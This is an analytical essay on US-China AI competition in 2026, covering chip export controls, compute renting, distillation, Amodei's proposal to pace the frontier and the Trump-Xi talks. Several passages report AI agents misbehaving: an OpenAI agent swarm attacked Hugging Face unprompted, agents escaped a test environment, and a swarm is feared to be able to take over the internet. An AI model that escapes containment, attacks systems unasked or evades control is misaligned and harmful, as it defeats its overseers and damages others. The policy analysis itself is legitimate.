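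Chinese companies' statements are good evidence of a chip shortage. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not money. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a paper on competition with China, quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who called the effect of American chip supplies "huge, really huge". Companies that want permission to import chips have a reason to stress shortages, but these remarks contradict Beijing's message that controls are futile. In July 2026 Moonshot AI stopped accepting new subscribers because Kimi K3 had attracted more users than the company expected. That is weaker evidence, since a popular service can run short of chips in any country.

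China's substitution of domestic chips for foreign ones has grown since the controls began. Its main national chip fund raised about 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024. Huawei's shipments of Ascend chips have also risen, though many of the chips used processor dies from Taiwan. Beijing has barred foreign AI chips from new state-funded data centres, according to the Reuters report mentioned earlier.

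More money has not yet produced enough chips to close the gap. Huawei's output was very small compared with Nvidia's in 2026, and one analysis cited by Anthropic expects Huawei's output as a share of Nvidia's to halve in 2027. Huawei could still make many more chips in 2027 than in 2026, because its share falls whenever Nvidia's output grows faster.

Smuggling cases give some idea of the incentive to evade export controls. US prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion of servers to China. If each server held eight chips and cost between $300,000 and $500,000, the servers would have contained 40,000 to 67,000 chips. These are allegations, and the cases prosecutors discover are little evidence of how many they miss.

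Renting may have become the most important of these responses. The Institute for Progress estimated that rented capacity abroad could make up a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027, according to Singh in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*. Given the institute's totals of 4.6 million and 8.8 million H100 equivalents, rented capacity would grow from about 1.2 million to 2.9 million. Renting would supply about two-fifths of the growth in China's AI compute during 2027, so the November rule could slow that growth considerably if strictly enforced.

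### Why the cause is hard to isolate

China wanted its own chips long before the US export controls of October 2022. It set up its national chip fund in 2014 and announced the Made in China 2025 plan in 2015, and Huawei launched its Ascend 910 AI chip in 2019. The United States had also restricted Huawei's access to foreign chips by 2020, so even the years just before 2022 don't show how China would have acted without US restrictions.

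The release of ChatGPT also makes it harder to tell how the controls affected China's spending on AI chips. OpenAI released it less than eight weeks after the first controls, and demand for AI chips then rose around the world, so China would probably have spent more on them even without the controls. Researchers would need to know how much China would have spent with free access to Nvidia's chips, and no comparable country went through the same boom without the controls.

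Chinese companies bought very few H200s after Washington permitted their sale, though they should have returned to Nvidia if controls were the main reason they had switched to Chinese chips. Beijing may always have preferred Chinese chips, or it may have learned from the controls not to depend on American ones. The low sales fit both explanations. The second could hold even if the controls were loose, because a buyer who expects Washington to reverse itself has reason to find another supplier while sales are legal.

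### The case for a wider lead

Anthropic's paper, published in May 2026, compares two scenarios for 2028, when the company expects AI to be transforming economies and armed forces. In the first, the United States stops China from smuggling chips, renting them abroad and distilling American models, and tightens controls on chipmaking tools. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and China does not match the capabilities of new American models until 2029 or 2030. In the second, the United States leaves these gaps open. Chinese models are only months behind, and China gains an advantage by adopting them faster and selling them cheaply abroad.

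The argument for the first scenario starts with the claim that a developer with more chips can run more experiments and find better algorithms. AI that helps with research would make this advantage grow. Anthropic argues that a wide lead would keep the most dangerous capabilities from an authoritarian government for longer, and make Beijing more willing to cooperate on safety. It also thinks developers in a close race would feel pressure to skip safety work. *Racing to the Precipice* supports this, since the teams in its model that knew they were nearly level cut safety the most.

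Anthropic sells models that compete with cheaper Chinese ones, so the policies it recommends would help its business. More seriously, its account can explain almost any result, because Anthropic can credit the controls if China falls behind and blame loopholes if China keeps up. The November rule could partly test the account. If BIS enforces the rule strictly and Chinese companies lose most of their rented chips, but their models are still only about seven months behind at the end of 2027, Anthropic would have to show that distillation or smuggling had made up the difference.

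The case for export controls also depends on timing. In the invented example, controls leave China with fewer chips than it would otherwise have for the first few years, and more after that. The early shortage matters most if the crucial period ends in 2028, but if the competition lasts for decades, a stronger Chinese chip industry could outweigh the benefit of a temporary lead.

### The case that denial speeds China up

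Opponents argue that controls confirm Beijing's fear of containment. Chinese leaders who believe that Washington wants to hold back their whole economy will invest more in domestic chips and distrust any American offer of mutual restraint. The controls then increase political support for the programme they were meant to slow, and the United States has less to threaten China with once Chinese chips are good enough.

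American documents partly support the fear. The 2022 rule focused on military and surveillance uses, but the January 2026 rule on the H200 says its conditions are partly meant to keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding America's. In May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that using Huawei's Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" broke American rules, which would have included Chinese companies using Chinese chips in China. It later changed this to a warning about risks. A spokesperson for China's commerce ministry replied that "tripping others won't make you run faster", as quoted in Global Times' *China urges US to correct Huawei chip curbs* (2025).

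Beijing's public complaints don't show how much the controls changed its plans, because officials would have reason to protest whether they were frightened, looking for concessions or both. In Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*, the scholar Chen Hong called the November rule technological containment but blamed it on domestic pressure and rivalry between departments. China was pushing for its own chips before the controls, which weakens the argument that they created the programme. More plausibly, the controls made an existing programme more urgent and silenced Chinese companies that would rather have bought from Nvidia.

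The evidence that controls have made compute scarcer in China is stronger than the evidence that they have sped up Chinese chip production. Their effect on trust is harder to measure and could matter more for an agreement. Washington could offer to relax the controls in return for verified restraint, but Beijing would have to believe the offer would last, and in 2026 alone the United States opened sales of the H200 and then restricted the renting of compute.

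China threatened countermeasures two days before the Shenzhen meeting, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. Trump and Xi were friendly in public but left the chip dispute unresolved, Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The US-China trade truce was due to expire on 10 January 2027, about five weeks before the deadline for foreign data centres to get licences.

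## The 2026 dispute over slowing down

In Shenzhen, Trump and Xi also talked about AI safety, two months into a public argument over whether the United States could slow its AI companies down without losing to China. Dario Amodei of Anthropic started much of that argument with his 12 September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026).

Amodei had two reasons for wanting to slow down. AI systems had begun to help build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, which could advance faster than people's ability to control the systems. That summer, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He thought an extra year or two before AI reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used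 the time to work on safety.

He proposed three steps. Outside evaluators would work inside every frontier company, companies in democracies would agree on limits to the pace of progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic promised to take the first step whatever others did.

Amodei wrote that the second step, pacing in democracies, is "limited by the lead that US companies have over authoritarian regimes", in a passage that Qian quotes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*. He warned that Chinese projects will pull ahead if American companies slow down by more than that lead.

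The extra year Amodei hoped for is longer than the American lead. Chinese models were about seven months behind on average, or perhaps nine counting the time American companies hold their models back. If American companies took an extra year to reach a dangerous level of capability and China's pace did not change, China would get there three to five months before them. Amodei's plan therefore requires a longer American lead, slower Chinese progress, or both.

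Amodei asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and remote access to data centres (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). He believes such measures could widen the US lead over the next three to five years (Kumari, 2026, *AI slow down*). But the swarm he feared was only 6 to 12 months away, so much of the added lead might come too late.

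The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* objects that Amodei asks the United States to slow down while pulling further ahead. The two aims are compatible if export controls slow China more than pacing slows the United States. The article's better objection comes from a game-theory model by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In one of its cases, the leader pauses and the follower sprints to take advantage. The follower stops sprinting only when it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, and having fewer chips does not make it more afraid. By the article's count, Amodei wrote three paragraphs about chips and one sentence about sharing AI incident data with Beijing.

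In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks what China would lead in, and warns that an overwhelming American lead could make Beijing think it was running out of time to act. He cites a 2025 report suggesting that China might act against Taiwan before the lead became permanent. In that case, the American lead would increase the risk of war, even though it was supposed to make pacing safe.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". He proposed laws that would include speed limits on recursive self-improvement, and he wanted talks with China to go ahead while export controls stayed in place.

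### How much China gains by following

The ceiling would matter less if Chinese progress slowed along with American progress. ChinaTalk considers the Institute for Progress's work the best on this question, and summarises its reasoning in three steps:

1. Leading American developers have about 16 times as much compute as Chinese ones.
2. Going by how capability has grown with compute in the past, this should put the Americans about 13 months ahead.
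3. Distillation recovers about 6.5 of those months for China, an estimate that draws on scarce evidence such as DeepSeek's own experiments.

The remaining 6.5 months are close to the measured gap.

The second step depends on how fast compute grows at the frontier. If it grows by a factor of g each year, a follower with 1/R of the leader's compute is ln R / ln g years behind. With R = 16 and g = 5, the follower is about 21 months behind. A 13-month lag requires g to be about 13. Fivefold growth in compute could produce the same lag if better algorithms also made each FLOP 2.6 times as useful every year. But the follower would then need the same algorithms as the leader, so on this reading the 13-month figure already depends on American methods reaching China freely.

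The ratio of 16 is also uncertain. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the American advantage at about 9 to 1 for the two countries as a whole, and about 3.5 to 1 for one leading American developer against a Chinese counterpart. The table converts each ratio into months and subtracts a measured gap of seven months. The remainder is the amount that must be attributed to fast-following.

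| American compute advantage | Lead if g = 13 | Lead if g = 5 | Left for fast-following to explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 (leading developers together) | 13 months | 21 months | 6–14 months |
| 9 (whole countries) | 10 months | 16 months | 3–9 months |
| 3.5 (one developer against another) | 6 months | 9 months | 0–2 months |

The last row fits poorly with the view that Chinese AI depends heavily on American models. Individual companies train models, so it is arguably right to compare single developers, and that comparison leaves almost nothing for fast-following to explain. Parrack's figure is rough, and compute ratios alone can't settle how much China owes to copying. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimated that a tenfold advantage amounts to a lead of one to two years, which is nearly as wide a range.

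DeepSeek used distillation to train a small model on 800,000 examples from its most powerful one, and the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. This shows that distillation works, but not how many months it saves a company building a leading model. Anthropic has reported copying on a large scale, with five Chinese companies collecting more than 180 million messages from its models in five months.

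Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft estimates that China's gap could almost double without distillation. The same article puts the current gap at three to six months. Khan's estimate agrees with the Institute for Progress's, but he has also written for the institute, so the two may not be independent.

ChinaTalk argues that fast-following is worth more than 6.5 months, because Chinese developers can also steal secrets, use methods that Americans have already proven, and buy older training data at much lower prices. It also adds two months to the American lead to account for unreleased models. If the compute advantage is worth only 13 months, these two corrections conflict, because a true lead of nine months would leave only four months for fast-following to explain. Both can be right only if China would be more than 13 months behind without American help, which is possible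 if it also lost access to American methods.

A better test began in the autumn of 2026, when American companies made distillation harder. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new defences cut the data distillers collect by 90–99%. OpenAI says its testers' success rate at recovering a model's hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%. If distillation narrows the gap by six months and the defences last, the gap should widen noticeably. Tom's Hardware reported an estimate that the gap could grow to nine months. Washington restricted rented chips at almost the same time, so it will be hard to tell which measure caused any change.

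### Limiting inputs or delaying releases

In December 2026 ChinaTalk used these estimates to examine how two kinds of American slowdown would affect Chinese AI. In one, the government limits what companies put into research, such as compute or the use of AI to automate the work. In the other, companies build as fast as before but hold each new model back longer for testing.

Limits on compute would shorten the American lead less than they seem to, because each step up in capability takes a multiple of the compute needed for the last one. Sixteen is four doublings, so if a 16-fold advantage is worth 13 months, each halving of American compute removes about 3.3 months. A single halving would reduce the compute lead to 9.8 months. If fast-following still recovered 6.5 months for China, the United States would be 3.3 months ahead. If it always recovered half of the compute lead, the United States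 would be 4.9 months ahead. ChinaTalk concludes that such limits would reduce the American lead but probably not eliminate it.

A permanent cap on American research compute would shrink the US lead more than a single cut would. The Institute for Progress expects China's total compute to nearly double in 2027. If American research compute stayed fixed while the Chinese developers' compute doubled, the United States would lose another 3.3 months of lead, measured at the old pace of progress. That would use up the smaller of the two leads above within about a year. To prevent this, the cap would have to rise with China's compute, or Washington would have to keep that compute from growing.

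Parrack is more optimistic because he cares less about how many months are gained or lost than about how much AI each country can run. Suppose the United States has nine units of compute and China has one. If China uses half a unit for research and the United States matches it, the United States has 8.5 units left to run AI for its economy and armed forces, 17 times China's remaining half. This calculation treats the United States as one project. If five American companies each matched China's research, they would have 6.5 units left between them, still 13 times as much as China. Parrack adds that a steadier pace might lose little time, because OpenAI's safety failures had already forced it to pause training and cancel a release.

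Delayed releases work differently. If fast-following saves China about six months and American companies hold their models for an extra six months, Chinese developers lose about six months of new models to learn from. The next table shows where China would stand once the delay has had its full effect, assuming it starts seven months behind public American models and nine months behind internal ones.

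| Effect of the delay on China | Months behind internal American models | Months behind public American models |
|---|---|---|
| Before the delay | 9 | 7 |
| No effect | 9 | 1 |
| Costs China three months | 12 | 4 |
| Costs China six months | 15 | 7 |

The effect of a delay on each gap depends on how much China relies on new American models. If China depended on them completely, it would stay seven months behind the public models and fall further behind the internal ones. If it didn't depend on them at all, the internal gap would stay at nine months, but the public gap would almost vanish. Officials who watched the rankings might then conclude that the delay was giving China the lead, even though the internal gap had not changed. ChinaTalk expects the internal gap to hold and perhaps to widen.

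ChinaTalk does not count a release delay as pacing, because capabilities keep growing inside the companies. A delay would also do little to prevent another Hugging Face incident, since OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment. Extra months of testing help only if the test environment is secure.

### Why China might not slow down

China's past dependence on American models is uncertain evidence of what it would do without new ones. Chinese companies copied partly because it was cheap and fast. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, has banned his AI laboratory from distilling other companies' models, according to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*. A Chinese outlet paraphrased him as saying that copying Claude could keep closing the gap but would make it difficult to get ahead. Another report said the motive was to avoid angering the White House. If more companies follow ByteDance,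 China will depend less on American models just as Americans start to rely on that dependence.

Chinese developers have made important discoveries of their own, especially in efficiency. DeepSeek found a way to reduce the memory its models need to keep track of long texts. ChinaTalk doubts that such work could replace what China gets from the United States. It cites Anson Ho of Epoch AI, who sees little reason why companies with less compute should find better algorithms faster than companies with more. This is a good argument against China overtaking American companies that are working at full speed, but it applies less to a race in which the Americans have agreed to run fewer experiments.

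During a slowdown, Chinese companies would also still have access to everything that is already public. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes how a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, a model that predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release and with little public information. Sometimes knowing that something is possible is enough to reproduce it. Developers who use a model for software work can also see the code it writes and the tools it uses, even when the company that built it hides the model's reasoning. Chinese companies can keep the code that passes its tests and train their own models on it.

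China's chip supply could grow faster than expected if smugglers or foreign data centres got round the new controls. Parrack also considers whether China could pool its compute while American companies could not. If the leading American company had 3.5 times as much compute as each of four Chinese companies, the four together would have more than the American leader.

AI that speeds up its own development could help either side. Parrack estimates that 3.5 times as much compute makes research about 1.9 times as fast, because extra experiments and AI researchers help less and less. This favours the United States as long as its companies are allowed to use the advantage. A limit on automated research would remove some of that advantage, and China might not adopt the same limit. If American companies slowed to half speed, a seven-month lead would last 14 months, but only seven if automation also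 raised China's pace by half.

In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues propose waiting before imposing limits. They want the government to set thresholds for when automated research becomes severely dangerous. A company that crossed one would have an incentive to move resources from its riskiest research to safety work or to wider use of existing AI. Meanwhile, the United States would extend its lead to gain time and bargaining power. They say they aren't sure the benefits of pacing AI development outweigh the drawbacks. Their plan suits that uncertainty if the thresholds give enough warning.

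### What the two governments said and agreed

Neither government supported Amodei's plan. The day after he published it, the state-run Global Times dismissed it as a "Cold War playbook" for AI, according to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026). On 14 September the Chinese Foreign Ministry complained of "fearmongering", and Trump called efforts to slow AI a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China surpass the United States.

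Beijing's reply is weak evidence of how it would answer an offer to slow down together. Amodei's plan came from a company, and it combined cooperation with tighter limits on Chinese chips. Washington had not offered mutual restraint.

Xi visited Washington from 24 to 26 September. At the White House he said that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control", as DNA India's *Will US, China Agree To Slow Down AI?* reported. Trump had said beforehand that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is". The governments agreed to set up a channel to communicate about AI incidents and to hold an AI dialogue in November. Trump then told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

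The White House also said the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", or SI, because Trump thinks "artificial" means fake. In the Trump administration's statements, SI therefore means AI in general, including today's systems. Most researchers use "superintelligence" only for AI far beyond human ability, so a reader could easily mistake an American promise about SI for one about machines that don't exist yet. Xinhua's English reports continued to use the term "AI".

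The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, had urged both sides to discuss how to moderate the speed of AI development. The incident channel has a narrower purpose. It could help in a crisis by stopping one country from mistaking the other's runaway agents for a deliberate attack. But a government could report every accident promptly and still train larger models in secret, so each side would learn little from the channel about whether its rival is slowing down.

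Bessent had announced the start of the dialogue by 11 November, judging by a report linked in Sputnik's *Trump, Xi Agree AI Should Not Be Allowed to Decide* (2026). On 19 November, before meeting Xi in Shenzhen, Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders that "we oppose any form of globalist regulation", according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*.

The two sides described the Shenzhen talks differently. On 20 November Bessent said the leaders had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions by AI, and that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions" (Frudd, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*, 2026). Trump announced "joint guardrails" the same day and said both leaders wanted moderate safety regulations. Xinhua reported only that Xi had told Trump the countries should work together to prevent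 security risks and "ensure that AI remains under human control", wording that does not mention military decisions (quoted in Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026).

An earlier agreement was narrower but better documented. In November 2024 Xi and President Biden affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. The White House put this in a written statement, and the official Chinese summary echoed it. The 2026 agreement, as Bessent described it, covers far more decisions, but his evidence was his own account in a television interview.

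Even a firm promise about military decisions would not limit the development of frontier models. Bessent separated the two issues, saying that human involvement in military decisions had "nothing to do with competition" and that the United States "must stay ahead" in the AI race. Trump and Xi planned to meet again at the G20 summit near Miami in December.

### Reasons and justifications

Statements by American officials suggest that they don't follow Amodei's rule, under which their view of the lead would determine how much they were willing to slow down. They have argued for much the same policy whether they described the lead as large, small or shrinking. In September Trump put the American lead at a year or more and mentioned estimates of two years, well above the measured gap. He gave the lead as a reason not to slow down. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, put it at six to nine months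 and concluded that "every month counts", as quoted in 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. When Kimi K3 came out in July, Sacks argued that China's progress showed the United States had to avoid excessive regulation, NDTV reported.

Trump could still believe what he says about China. He told reporters after Shenzhen that "whoever wins SI wins". If he believes this, he faces something like the prisoner's dilemma, in which building is the better choice whatever China does, so better estimates of China's progress would not change his mind.

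But Trump also gave a reason unrelated to China. He said he was open to reasonable regulation unless it would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". That concern might have been enough for him to refuse a slowdown even if China had been five years behind. Competition with China probably strengthened his refusal and certainly made it easier to defend, but his public statements don't show how much each reason mattered.

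Amodei's view of China seems to have influenced his proposal more than Anthropic's commercial interest in tighter controls, which does not explain why he asked his own industry to slow down. Events at American companies convinced him that AI should slow down, and his estimate of the lead over China limited how far he would go. He stated that limit as a rule, so a different lead would change his recommendation.

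A company can stop for a while without any reassurance about China, as OpenAI did when it paused training because its own agents had escaped. But these pauses delayed it by only weeks or months, and the American government did not have to explain to voters why a rival was catching up.

Beijing's beliefs are harder to separate from its justifications. The charge of containment fits Amodei's essay, which openly asked for restrictions on China, but it is also useful to a government that wanted its own chips anyway. On 13 September Chen Yixin, a top Chinese security official, published an essay that accused "certain nations" of using their advantages in AI to hinder other countries' innovation. He also warned that AI in the hands of hostile forces could threaten China's political system. If Chinese leaders share that fear, they have reason both to build faster and to want limits on American AI.

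The new restrictions on chips and distillation could test American motives better than anything said in 2026. If Chinese models are 18 months behind at the end of 2027, the American lead will be three times as large as it was. American officials' earlier concern about the lead was probably a real constraint if they then become willing to slow down, but probably not if they still refuse and cite the lead as the reason.
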